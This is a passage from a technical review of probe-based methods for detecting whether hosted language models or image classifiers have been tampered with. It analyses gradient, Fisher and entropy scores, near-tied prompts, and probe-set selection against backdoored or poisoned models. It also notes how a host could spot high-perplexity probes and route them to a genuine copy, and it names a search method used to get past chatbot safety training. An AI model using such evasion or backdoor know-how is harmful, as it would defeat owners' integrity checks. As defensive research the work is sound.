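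The number of outputs is a separate problem, because the Frobenius norm uses one gradient per output. An exact calculation for Qwen2.5 would take about 150,000 backward passes for each prompt. A random estimate takes much less computation. The program gives every logit a random sign, adds up the signed logits and takes the gradient of that sum. The squared length of that gradient equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average, because the cross terms cancel.

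A similar method estimates the trace of the Fisher information, $\mathrm{tr}\,F$. The program draws a token from the model's own distribution and takes the squared length of the gradient of its log-probability. Hu and colleagues justify their own score partly on the grounds that the trace requires products of derivatives for every token. Sampling avoids that, but the estimate is noisy for prompts where the model is confident, because most of the trace then comes from tokens that are rarely drawn.

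### The output-layer shortcut

Bai and colleagues avoid second derivatives by considering only the output layer. Their method, ESF, rests on a short calculation. If $U$ is the output layer's matrix and $r$ the last internal vector, the weight $U_{jk}$ affects only logit $j$, at the rate $r_k$. The Jacobian with respect to $U$ therefore contains each coordinate of $r$ once for every token. If the vocabulary has $v$ tokens,

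$$\left\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial U}\right\|_F = \sqrt{v}\,\|r\|.$$

Since $v$ is the same for every prompt, ranking prompts by this gradient gives the same order as ranking them by $\|r\|$. Computing $\|r\|$ takes one forward pass, and increasing it requires only an ordinary gradient.

On two Nvidia H20 processors, the shortcut reduced the time to make one probe for Qwen2.5-7B from 509 to 147 seconds, and the memory from 101 to 63 GB. Bai and colleagues report average reductions of 71.5% in time and 37.3% in memory across five models. They make 2,500 candidates per model. Making these one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B would take about four days with the shortcut and fifteen with the full gradient.

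The shortcut also makes single probes somewhat weaker. Bai and colleagues compared the two scores on models with a backdoor trained into the last three layers. A single probe optimised for the full gradient detected the change in Qwen-2.5-0.5B in 62.2% of trials, compared with 47.6% for an ESF probe. The full gradient did better on all five models, by 7.5 percentage points on average. With five probes, both methods detected at least 99.6% of the changes.

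### Do the layers' sensitivities rise together?

When someone trains only the last three transformer layers, the output matrix $U$ does not change, so ESF's score measures sensitivity to weights that nobody has changed. The tampering changes $r$ by $\delta r$, which moves the logits by $U\,\delta r$. The length of $r$ does not appear in this expression, so a long $r$ helps only if it comes with a larger $\delta r$.

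Bai and colleagues argue that it does, because the sensitivities of all layers rise and fall together. They model the network as a stack of layers, each applying a matrix, an activation function and a normalisation. They assume that no layer stretches a vector by a factor of less than $m$ or more than $M$. From this they derive that the ratio between the sensitivities of any two layers lies between two positive constants.

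Those constants can be far apart. In the proof, the upper constant divided by the lower one is at least $(M/m)^{L-i-1}$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $i$ is the position of the layer being compared. If $M/m$ is only 2, the range for the first layer of a 24-layer model spans a factor of about four million. A range that wide allows one layer's sensitivity to double while another's falls a thousandfold.

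The corollary about the whole network has the same weakness. If one layer's sensitivity grows by a factor $\rho$, the total is at least $\rho\,C_{\min}/C_{\max}$ times its old value, where $C_{\min}$ and $C_{\max}$ bound the ratio of the total to that layer's sensitivity. This guarantees a rise only when $\rho$ is greater than $C_{\max}/C_{\min}$, which could be in the millions, but Bai and colleagues conclude that the total rises whenever $\rho$ is greater than 1.

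A two-layer example shows that the total sensitivity can fall while the last layer's rises. Suppose the first layer triples the second coordinate of its input and leaves the first coordinate unchanged, the last layer is the identity matrix, and there is no activation function or normalisation. The assumed limits then hold with $m = 1$ and $M = 3$. Changing the input from (2.5, 0) to (0, 1) raises the last layer's sensitivity from 3.54 to 4.24 but lowers the first layer's from 3.54 to 1.41, so the total falls from 5.00 to 4.47. An owner who looked only at the last layer would therefore pick (0, 1), even though it is the worse probe.

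The experimental evidence is more encouraging. When Bai and colleagues increased the last layer's gradient over 1,000 steps on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the gradients of nearby layers and of the whole model followed the same trend. This result covers only one small model, and the curves are rescaled to a common range, so they show the direction of the change but not its size. The comparison with the full gradient covers more models, but the tampering was confined to the last three layers, where a score based on the output layer is most likely to work. A similar comparison for changes to early layers would be a harder test.

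### What the final normalisation leaves to vary

There is a further difficulty with using $\|r\|$ as a score. Current language models normalise their internal vector just before the output layer, which largely fixes its length. A common version, RMSNorm, takes a vector $u$ with $N$ coordinates and computes

$$r_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{\sqrt{N}\,u_k}{\|u\|},$$

where the gains $\gamma_k$ are learned weights that are the same for every prompt. If all the gains were equal to $\gamma$, then $\|r\|$ would be $\gamma\sqrt{N}$ for every prompt, and there would be nothing to maximise.

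With unequal gains, $\|r\|$ depends on the direction of $u$ but not on its length. For example, with two coordinates whose gains are 1 and 2, $\|r\|$ is 1.41 if $u$ lies entirely along the first, 2.83 if it lies entirely along the second, and 2.24 if its two components are equal. Maximising $\|r\|$ therefore finds prompts whose internal vector points towards the coordinates with large gains. These prompts are more sensitive to random changes in the output matrix, but it is unclear why they should be more sensitive to changes anywhere else.

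Bai and colleagues describe the vector as the penultimate layer's output, which could also mean $u$, the vector before normalisation. The length of $u$ can vary, but maximising it could be counterproductive. Because normalisation divides by $\|u\|$, doubling the length of $u$ halves the effect of a given shift in $u$ on the logits.

Their plot for Qwen-2.5-0.5B doesn't show which vector they used. Its scale for vector lengths runs from 1,800 to 2,500, and its scale for gradient lengths ends at 80,000. By the formula $\sqrt{v}\,\|r\|$, the gradient should be about 390 times as long as the vector, or more than 700,000, so the plotted gradient must be a different quantity from the one in the formula.

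Normalisation also breaks an assumption behind the claim that the layers rise together. The proof assumes that every layer passes on a change in any direction with at least some minimum strength. Because normalisation discards length, making $u$ longer without turning it has almost no effect on $r$, so the minimum for that direction is practically zero. The assumption therefore fails even for ordinary gains, although Bai and colleagues say that it fails only in pathological cases, such as gains driven to zero.

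ESF's probes nevertheless detect tampering much more often than natural prompts do, possibly for a reason that has little to do with $\|r\|$. The optimised prompts are gibberish, and a model may spread its probability over many possible next tokens when continuing gibberish, which would make that distribution easy to disturb. ESF's control prompts are natural text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a high score from the effect of being gibberish. Unoptimised random strings of tokens would be a better control.

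### The entropy gradient

Hu and colleagues, who share several authors with the ESF paper, use a score that does depend on the token probabilities. Their method, RESF, looks for prompts that maximise

$$\|\nabla H\| - \lambda H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the first token's distribution, $\nabla H$ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The first term is large when a small weight change would alter the entropy quickly. The second term penalises prompts that the unaltered model answers unpredictably, since these could cause false alarms.

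The entropy gradient is related to the Fisher information. Differentiating $H = -\sum_y p_y \ln p_y$ gives

$$\nabla H = -\sum_y (1 + \ln p_y)\,\nabla p_y = -\sum_y p_y \ln p_y\,\nabla \ln p_y = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ \nabla \ln p).$$

The 1 drops out because the probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. For the same reason, $\nabla \ln p$ averages zero over the model's own distribution, which makes the remaining sum a covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of this covariance is at most the variance of $\ln p$ times the total variance of $\nabla \ln p$. That total variance is the trace of the Fisher information, so

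$$\mathrm{tr}\,F \ge \frac{\|\nabla H\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln p)}.$$

Hu and colleagues state this bound with $(\ln v)^2$ in place of the variance because they claim that $|1 + \ln p|$ never exceeds $\ln v$. This is false for unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $\ln v$ is 11.9, but $|1 + \ln p|$ is 22 for a token with a probability of $10^{-10}$.

Their bound is still correct, because the variance of $\ln p$ is at most the average of $(\ln p)^2$, which cannot exceed $(\ln v)^2$ once the vocabulary has 16 or more tokens. The function $p(\ln p)^2$ is concave for $p$ below $1/e$, about 0.37, so tokens in that range contribute most to the average when they are equally likely. At most two tokens can be above $1/e$, and each of those contributes less than its own probability. Adding the contributions from the two groups gives the limit.

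A lower bound guarantees that a prompt with a large entropy gradient has a large Fisher trace, but it does not limit the Fisher trace of prompts with a small entropy gradient, which may be excellent probes. In the two-token example from the previous section, the entropy gradient is $-p(1-p)(w \cdot r)\,r$. Its length is 0.21 for prompt C, 0.044 for B and 0 for A, so it ranks the prompts C, B, A, while Fisher information ranks them A, C, B.

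Prompt A scores zero because its two tokens are exactly tied. Entropy is at its maximum there, so a small shift towards either token leaves it almost unchanged, even though the probabilities change quickly. The score is also zero when any number of tied tokens share all the probability. For a given $\|r\|$, the two-token entropy gradient is largest when the more likely token has a probability of about 0.82.

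Dividing by the actual variance would fix the ranking in this example. With two tokens, $\|\nabla H\|^2/\mathrm{Var}(\ln p)$ equals the Fisher trace for B and C, and it approaches the right value as a prompt gets close to a tie, though at the tie itself it is zero divided by zero. With more than two tokens, the ratio is only a lower bound on the trace, but a tighter one than the published bound. RESF does not use the variance, although computing it would take almost no extra work because the forward pass already gives every $\ln p$.

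The output-layer shortcut also works for these scores. The table gives the formulas for the output layer's weights, excluding its bias terms. The last three columns show the values for two tokens with $\|r\| = 1$, and each column uses a different pair of probabilities.

| Score | Formula for the output layer | 99.8% and 0.2% | 88% and 12% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient (ESF) | $\sqrt{v}\,\lVert r\rVert$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
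| Fisher information (trace) | $\lVert r\rVert^2\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right)$ | 0.005 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Entropy gradient (first term of RESF) | $\lVert r\rVert\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2(\ln p_i+H)^2}$ | 0.021 | 0.30 | 0 |

All three can be computed with only a forward pass, so an owner could increase any of them without computing second derivatives. ESF's score is the same for all three pairs of probabilities, although the Fisher information differs about a hundredfold between the first pair and the last.

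The entropy penalty changes the ranking again. In the two-token example, B, the prompt with the least Fisher information, overtakes C and ranks first once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.48. Hu and colleagues defend the penalty with a proposition that the chance of any token other than the most likely one is at most $H/\ln v$. That is wrong for a large vocabulary. If two tokens out of 150,000 have a probability of 0.5 each, the formula gives 6%, but the true chance is 50%. The chance is, however, at most $H$, because $H \ge -\ln p_{\max} \ge 1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. Low entropy therefore does make answers stable, but for a vocabulary of this size the guarantee is about twelve times weaker than the published one.

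### From vectors to tokens

Gradient ascent produces a list of vectors, which must be converted to text because an API accepts only text. The two language-model papers explain this conversion in different amounts of detail. Bai and colleagues write the update as if a prompt were continuous and could change by small amounts, and they do not describe how the result becomes tokens.

Hu and colleagues use the RESF score to create prompts in two stages. They start with 20 random tokens from the vocabulary and replace them with their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. These vectors form a soft prompt, which can change continuously and need not match any real tokens. In the first stage, an optimiser adjusts the soft prompt for 500 steps to raise the score.

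The second stage takes 200 steps to turn the soft prompt into real tokens, using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method best known for finding strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. A 20-token prompt has about three million possible single-token swaps in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, far too many to try. The method uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, computes the true score for some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps will help, because it describes the effect of small changes and a swap is a large one. Converting the soft prompt's vectors to tokens may also lose some of the score gained in the first stage.

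*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection (2025)* uses the same search to create ownership fingerprints, which are prompts for which a model gives one chosen token a slightly higher probability than another. It keeps the beginning of each prompt fixed and optimises only the ending, because changing the whole prompt gave weaker results in its experiments. Ownership fingerprints have to keep working after fine-tuning, so this finding may not carry over to tamper detection, but a fixed beginning would be easy to test.

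Generating 100 RESF probes for a 7-billion-weight model takes about 8 hours on two H20 processors, or nearly five minutes per probe. Computing the score doesn't require second derivatives, but raising it does, even though Hu and colleagues present the entropy gradient as a way to avoid second-order calculations. They attribute the long running time to these derivatives. They say they must optimise one prompt at a time because the score needs a separate gradient for each prompt, and standard software returns only the average over a batch. PyTorch's torch.func module can compute separate gradients, but each one takes 14 GB for a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits per number, so memory would still keep batches small.

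Optimised prompts are easy to recognise by their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Ordinary 20-token passages from Alpaca have a perplexity of about 20 on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, while RESF's probes average about 5,700 and ESF's about 5.6 million. A host that recognised the probes could send them to a genuine copy of the model, as it could with public benchmark questions.

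Bai and colleagues tried to make their probes look more natural by starting from Alpaca text and rewarding similarity to it. Perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate also fell, to 27.6% with one probe and 93.4% with five. Without this constraint, the lowest rates in their main tests were 43.4% and 99.2%. Hiding the optimised tokens inside ordinary text worked better. When they spread 20 optimised tokens through a 100-token passage in four groups, perplexity was 43 and detection stayed comparable. Hu and colleagues reached a perplexity of 32 by adding their 20 tokens to 100 tokens of Alpaca text. But averaging perplexity over a long passage can mask a few very strange words, so a host that measured it over short stretches might still notice them.

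### Ranking prompts that already exist

An owner could avoid most of this work by scoring a large collection of ordinary prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Scoring needs no second derivatives or token search, and the chosen prompts would look like normal traffic. Bai and colleagues do rank prompts in ESF, keeping the 500 highest-scoring of 2,500 candidates, but they have already optimised those candidates, so the ranking only removes the weaker results.

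No published study appears to have ranked natural prompts by parameter gradient alone and tested the top-ranked ones on altered models. Published comparisons with natural inputs use ordinary samples, which show how a typical prompt performs but not how well the best prompt in 100,000 would do.

In the closest work, *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) rank questions by a different kind of sensitivity to try to identify which model another model was derived from. They edit the text of each of 971 multiple-choice questions in 13 ways and record how far the probabilities of the four answers move. For each pair of models, they keep the 25 questions where the probabilities move most in both models, and compare the directions of those movements.

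This method found the correct parent for all 22 models tested, compared with 19 when it used all 971 questions and about 18 when it used 25 random ones. With so few models, the advantage over using every question is not statistically significant. Zeng and colleagues also measure sensitivity to changes in the text, and a prompt whose output changes a lot when it is reworded may not produce a large change when the weights change. Computing answer probabilities for 13,594 inputs took them under seven minutes per model on one workstation graphics card, so scoring a large pool by $\|r\|$ should take minutes, whereas optimisation takes hours or days.

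There is some evidence that the Fisher trace predicts how sensitive a model's layers are to weight changes. *NanoZK (2026)*, a system for proving cryptographically that a host ran the right model, uses the trace per weight to decide which layers to check first. On GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, this score had a correlation of about 0.9 with the damage done by random noise in each layer. The evidence does not cover prompts, but an owner could add noise to a private copy of the model to test whether the trace ranks them equally well.

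A pool can also yield good probes without gradients. Chauvin and colleagues sent 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine open models, three times each at zero temperature, and kept those that produced more than one answer. This left 105 to 1,182 prompts per model, roughly 0.5% to 6%. On commercial endpoints, a prompt selected for one model was hardly more likely than any other to work for a different model, so each model needs its own search. The selected prompts are near-tied inputs, which the entropy gradient would rank near the bottom.

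## Should a probe have a stable answer or a nearly tied one?

Researchers disagree about how sure the original model should be of its answer to a probe. RESF, the entropy-gradient method of Hu and colleagues, penalises uncertainty so that an unaltered model rarely gives an unexpected reply. Boundary methods select inputs for which two or more answers are almost equally likely, because a small weight change can then alter which answer the model gives. The better choice depends mainly on the sampling temperature and on how many replies the verifier can collect.

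### The case for a stable answer

If the original model answers a probe with the same token 99.9% of the time, getting a different token from one query is strong evidence of a change, because an unaltered model would do this only once in a thousand tries. One reply to a probe with two equally likely answers can't provide such evidence, since either answer is normal. If tampering makes one of the two certain, the verifier has to notice that the other has stopped appearing. An unaltered model gives $n$ identical replies with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$, so reaching the same one-in-a-thousand level takes 11 replies.

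Hu and colleagues tested the entropy penalty by removing each half of their objective in turn. They planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B using three kinds of fine-tuning and measured how often a single probe revealed the change.

| Objective | Full fine-tuning | Last three layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and low entropy (RESF) | 89.4% | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity only | 64.3% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
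| Low entropy only | 42.9% | 35.2% | 16.1% |
| None (unoptimised prompts) | 23.7% | 15.3% | 14.2% |

The combination clearly works better than either part alone, but the experiment provides little evidence about ties because none of the variants searched for them. Even the sensitivity-only version moves away from exact ties, because the entropy gradient is zero there.

The test that Hu and colleagues use probably also accounts for part of the gain from low entropy. It treats a token outside the original model's recorded list as a sign of tampering, but only if the token appears early enough. If the original produces an unlisted token once in 10,000 replies, such a token counts in any of the first 100 or so replies, but if it does so once in 100, the token counts only in the first reply. The rule is therefore of little use for an unpredictable probe.

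A stable answer also lets the verifier use more of the reply. Because the first token is nearly certain, the owner can append it to the prompt and optimise the probe for the second token too, and then the third. With a tied first token, only about half the replies would follow the continuation the owner had optimised for. Using three tokens instead of one raised single-probe detection from 62.1% to 86.2% for backdoors in the last three layers, and from 42.3% to 68.9% for LoRA. Each extra token takes another full optimisation run.

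### How much does low entropy guarantee?

The upper limit of $H/\ln v$ that Hu and colleagues give for the chance of an unexpected token (Proposition 5.1) is too low for fairly stable answers as well as for even splits. For example, if two tokens in a vocabulary of $v = 50{,}000$ have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy $H$ is 0.325 and the limit is 0.03, but the actual chance is 0.10.

The proof wrongly treats the best case as the worst case. It assumes that the leftover probability is spread evenly over all the other tokens. An even spread gives the most entropy for a given amount of leftover probability, so it gives the least leftover probability for a given entropy, about 0.02 at an entropy of 0.325. In the worst case, one other token has all the leftover probability, as in the example.

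The inequality $H \ge -\ln p_{\max}$, which gave the correct limit of $H$ in the previous section, also gives a slightly tighter one:

$$1 - p_{\max} \le 1 - e^{-H}.$$

In the example this gives 0.28, a valid but loose bound. To guarantee the top token 99% of the time using this bound, an owner needs an entropy of at most 0.01. The published formula would allow an entropy of 0.108, at which another token can appear 2.3% of the time.

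Hu and colleagues measured false positives by how often their full test flagged an unaltered model. That test compares the replies with a recorded distribution instead of counting every reply that differs from the top token, so their reported rates do not depend on this proposition.

A second proposition is that any weight change of a suitable size lowers the top token's probability, by an amount that grows with the entropy gradient. However, the proof covers only the direction of change that lowers this probability fastest. A change in the opposite direction raises it, as multiplying both weights by 1.1 did at prompt C in the two-token model. Small random changes are equally likely to raise or lower the probability, so about half of them make a stable answer more stable.

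### Why ties become so sensitive at low temperature

The main theoretical argument for ties comes from Chauvin and colleagues. It concerns the signal-to-noise ratio that governs the best possible test, which at temperature $T$ they rewrite in terms of the logits:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p\left(J_z h\right).$$

Here $J_z h$ holds the logit changes for a weight change in direction $h$, and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is their probability-weighted variance. Lowering the temperature increases the first factor, but its effect on the second depends on how many tokens share the highest logit.

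If one token leads the next by a gap $g$, every other token is at most $e^{-g/T}$ times as likely as the leader. As the temperature falls, the variance then shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the lead, they share all the probability equally in the low-temperature limit. The variance then approaches a fixed value, which is positive unless the change moves all the tied logits by the same amount. Dividing a positive value by $T^2$ makes the ratio grow without limit. Chauvin and colleagues call this sharp split a phase transition.

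In the two-token model, the trace of the Fisher information is $p(1-p)\|r\|^2/T^2$. The two tokens are exactly tied on prompt A, while on prompt C the model outputs the first token 88% of the time at $T = 1$.

| Temperature | Prompt A (tied) | Prompt C (gap of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 2.55 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.071 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 125 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Suppose somebody raises the first weight from 2 to 2.1 and the host samples at $T = 0.1$. At prompt A, the probability of the first token rises from 0.50 to 0.73, a change we could detect from a few dozen replies. At prompt C, the second token's probability falls from about two in a billion to less than one in a billion, a change nobody could observe.

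The theorem is about very small changes and is misleading about larger ones. A nearly tied probe needs more than one reply, even with unlimited Fisher information. Once a change moves the logit gap by several times the temperature, the model almost always gives the same answer, and the verifier needs a run of identical replies to be sure that the tie is broken. A stable probe can be useful even at low temperature if tampering is large enough to overturn the leading token, because the answer then flips completely and a single reply reveals it.

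Changing a stable answer takes a larger shift in the logits than changing a nearly tied one. If a token appears 99.9% of the time at $T = 0.7$, its logit is at least 4.8 above that of any other token, and tampering has to close that gap before another token becomes the most likely. When two tokens are exactly tied, a shift of less than 0.5 logits is enough to give one of them a 99% probability at $T = 0.1$.

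How close a tie must be also depends on the temperature. At $T = 0.1$, a two-token prompt with a gap of 0.1 keeps 79% of the information of an exact tie with the same $\|r\|$, but one with a gap of 1 keeps only about 0.02%. Under the formula, the information from a prompt with a nonzero gap $g$ peaks at about $T = g/2.4$, where the leading token has a probability of 92%. The peak value is about $0.44\,\|r\|^2/g^2$, so halving the gap quadruples it, provided that the verifier can also halve the temperature. For prompt C, the best temperature is 0.83, and the peak is only 0.11.

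### Finding ties by repeated sampling

Chauvin and colleagues based a method, B3IT, on this theorem. It finds ties using the gradient-free search from the previous section, which sends each short prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer.

This crude procedure measures part of the Fisher information. The chance that two replies to the same prompt differ is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is the second factor in the trace formula for the output layer. The search doesn't measure the other factor, the length of the internal vector $r$, so it can't separate highly sensitive ties from less sensitive ones. For a prompt with two possible tokens, three replies include both tokens with probability $3p(1-p)$. This is 75% for an exact tie, 27% for a 90–10 split and 3% for a 99–1 split, so the search favours close ties.

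Chauvin and colleagues chose three replies per prompt because that minimises the expected number of requests when ties are rare, though two replies do almost as well. If 1% of prompts are exact ties, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with two replies per prompt, 399 with three and 456 with four.

Ties were common on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints serving 78 models, using 1,000 single-token prompts for each, and found at least one tied prompt on 73% of them. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%. It rose to 78% when they included endpoints that show some reasoning before they respond, treating the first word of the reasoning as the answer. They found no ties on the remaining endpoints, roughly a fifth of the total, including two that hid their reasoning.

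If logits could take any value, exact ties would almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to small variations between runs. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the software stores logits in this format, two slightly different logits near 20 can easily round to the same number.

Answers can vary at a temperature of exactly zero because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how they round. Rounding alone would not vary the answers, because software that picks the largest logit can break a tie the same way every time. Chauvin and colleagues also noticed that many endpoints behave differently at zero than at temperatures just above it, and suspect that providers have written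 special rules for zero. The theorem's limit is therefore only an approximate guide to what an API does at zero. A slightly higher temperature makes more prompts look tied, but those prompts are less sensitive on average.

### Harmless changes can tip a tie too

A prompt sensitive to tiny changes in the weights is also sensitive to tiny changes in the arithmetic. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, always choosing the most likely token, and got different outputs. Whether a token flipped depended mainly on the size of the gap between the top two logits, relative to how much the format change shifted it. The error accumulated in earlier layers did not distinguish flipped tokens from the rest.

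*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same effect across 12 combinations of graphics-card type, number of cards and batch size. Rounding errors could swap the top two tokens, and 32-bit arithmetic made the outputs much more consistent. A host that moves a model to different hardware can therefore change the answer to a nearly tied probe without changing the weights.

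The search results of Chauvin and colleagues also suggest that ties depend on more than the weights. A prompt tied at one provider had 2.4 times the usual odds of being tied at another provider of the same model, while the ratio between different models was 1.07. If the weights alone determined the ties, the overlap for the same model should be much larger. Some of the shortfall may have other causes, since testing a prompt with three replies misses a quarter of exact ties and some providers serve quantized copies.

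A tie found on the owner's machine may not be a tie on the host's, and searching on the host's endpoint assumes that the copy there is still genuine. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, raise the second problem as an objection to making probes by black-box queries. B3IT can detect changes made after its first measurement, but it cannot establish that the model was genuine when that measurement was taken.

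Random numerical variation also limits how sensitive a tie can be. Suppose rounding shifts the logit gap randomly between replies, with standard deviation $s$. Even at zero temperature, an exact two-token tie then provides only as much information as it would at a temperature of about $0.63s$ without rounding. The Fisher information therefore levels off as the temperature falls, instead of growing without limit. A lasting shift after a hardware upgrade is a more serious problem, because from outside it looks like tampering.

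Du and colleagues tested recomputing the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the top two logits are close. On one type of graphics card, this raised exact agreement between formats by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed small batches by about 4%. A host that adopted it would give more consistent replies, but would probably also remove many of the ties that B3IT relies on.

### Boundary probes for image classifiers

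Researchers looked for near ties in image classifiers before anyone applied the idea to language models. IBSF, by Bai and colleagues, starts from an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels to maximise the entropy of the $K$ most likely categories, which moves the image towards a point where those categories meet. RESF, which tests language models, penalises entropy instead, even though four of its six authors also worked on IBSF. The reversal makes sense because a language model that samples its tokens would give varying answers to an uncertain prompt and so cause false alarms, whereas a classifier gives the same label to the same image every time.

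The theory behind IBSF is weaker than its results. It assumes that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction, so the average change in each category's probability is zero. It then measures sensitivity by cross-entropy, which is positive even when the model hasn't changed. The measure thus reduces to the entropy of the original prediction, so the proof shows only that predictions with more tied categories have higher entropy.

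A simpler argument explains why more categories should help. If $K$ categories are almost tied and a small change is equally likely to put any of them ahead, the label changes with probability $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two categories and 90% for ten. In tests on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, the detection rate for a single probe against attacks that target one particular image rose from 35.7% with $K = 2$ to 65.2% with $K = 10$. These rates are lower than predicted, which would happen if the images were not exactly on the boundary, but they also rise with $K$.

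The 50% figure also shows a limitation of fixed labels. If an image is just on one side of a two-way boundary, a small change to the model that moves the boundary further away leaves the image's label the same. Sampling from a tie avoids this limitation, because two answers become one whichever of them gains probability.

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines closeness to a boundary with a form of gradient sensitivity. It looks for places where the boundary is steep, meaning that the outputs change quickly with the weights, by making the $K$ highest logits both large and nearly equal. The trace formula for the output layer suggests why this could work, since near-equal logits increase the uncertainty factor and large logits usually require a long internal vector. The link is only approximate, because adding the same constant to every logit makes them larger without changing the probabilities.

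*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) tested 270 altered image classifiers. The label changed for 13% of gradient-norm probes, 46% of IBSF probes and 49% of SDBF probes, compared with 7% of ordinary images. A verifier who sees only labels can't detect even a large change in the output unless it crosses a decision boundary.

### Choosing by temperature, number of replies and access

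Ties have a much smaller advantage over moderately stable answers at ordinary temperatures than at low ones. For two-token prompts with the same $\|r\|$, an exact tie at $T = 1$ carries about 2.4 times as much information as a prompt whose top token has 88% probability. At $T = 0.1$, the ratio for the same two prompts is more than 100 million.

A verifier who can set the temperature close to zero and send each probe several times should therefore prefer probes with nearly tied answers, as long as the hardware stays the same. If the host fixes the temperature at around 0.7 and the verifier can get only one or two replies per probe, a probe with a sensitive but fairly stable answer is better. It will miss many slight changes, but a tied probe would not reveal them in so few replies either.

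RESF's results at different temperatures fit this account. Hu and colleagues recorded the original answers at 0.7 and then tested backdoored copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. Five probes together caught at least 99.99% of the changes at 0.7, but the guaranteed rate fell to about 85% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature of a model that already favours one token makes its replies more uniform and hides small changes, as the theorem predicts. The rate at 0.1 was still high, which suggests that the backdoor training often changed the leading token itself.

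The theorem may not explain the whole decline, because the test also became less likely to flag anything. Its false-positive rate on the unaltered model fell from 1.53% at temperature 0.7 to 0.03% at 0.1. Running tied prompts through the same test would have separated the two effects, but Hu and colleagues did not do this.

Hu and colleagues adapted one boundary method, PublicCheck, which uses an image generator to find pictures close to the line between two categories. On the backdoored language models, the adapted version detected only 11% to 14% of changes with a single probe, fewer than unoptimised prompts did under RESF's own test. This is poor evidence against probes with nearly tied answers, because the adaptation recorded only the likeliest token and so couldn't measure a shift in the balance between two answers. Hu and colleagues say random sampling made the method flag intact models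 too often, but that should also have raised its detection rate.

The choice matters much less for a verifier who receives log-probabilities. Without sampling noise, a shift of 0.1 in the logit gap is as easy to read from a gap of 2 as from a tie, if the API reports both tokens.

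## How should several probes be chosen together?

If an owner can send only five queries, choosing the five prompts with the highest scores can waste queries, because each prompt is scored without considering whether another would reveal the same changes.

### Two prompts that miss the same changes

Suppose a model has two weights, and the owner has three candidate prompts, P, Q and R. Each prompt gives one numerical output, which the verifier can read exactly. The gradients of these outputs with respect to the weights are (3, 0) for P, (2.5, 0) for Q and (0, 2) for R. Somebody moves the weights a distance of 0.1 in an unknown direction, and the verifier can detect any output change of at least 0.1.

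P alone misses about 22% of directions, those that mostly change the second weight. Q has the next-highest score, but adding it doesn't help because its gradient is parallel to P's and shorter, so its output always moves less than P's. P and R together miss no directions, even though R has the lowest score.

The same thing happens with billions of weights. With one probe, 8% of random changes move the output by less than a tenth of its standard deviation. Adding a second probe with a perpendicular gradient cuts the share that move both outputs by so little to 0.6%, while adding one with a parallel gradient leaves it at 8%.

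A parallel probe is somewhat useful to a black-box verifier, who has to average out sampling randomness. Information from independent replies adds up, so a reply to Q helps in much the same way as another reply to P, though neither can reveal a change to the second weight. In tests by Chauvin and colleagues, five near-tied prompts sampled ten times each detected changes better than one prompt sampled fifty times, with the same total number of samples. Some of that gain may come from not relying on a single prompt, which could happen to be weak.

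A simple formula helps in judging a set of probes. If each one detects a change with probability $q$, independently of the others, then $n$ of them detect it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Probes that complement one another do better than this, and probes that overlap do worse.

### Covering neurons

For image classifiers, He and colleagues choose probes that together activate as many neurons as possible. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, an outgoing weight $w$ contributes $w \times 0$ to the next layer, so its gradient is zero. He and colleagues use this to show that a small change to the weight doesn't affect the output, but a large change doesn't either, because $w \times 0$ is still zero. The neuron's incoming weights also have zero gradient, although a large enough change to them can switch the neuron on.

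The procedure starts with the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Finding the set that covers the most neurons is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The greedy procedure always covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best set of the same size.

He and colleagues compared choosing images for coverage with picking them at random from the same pool of 500 optimised images. To miss a compressed model only once in 100 million tests, a verifier needed 78 random picks or 31 images chosen for coverage. For the hidden trigger and the two poisoning attacks, the number fell from 10–14 to 3 or 4. One image missed the compressed model 48.9% of the time, so five independent images would miss it 2.8% of the time. Five images chosen for coverage missed it only 0.83% of the time.

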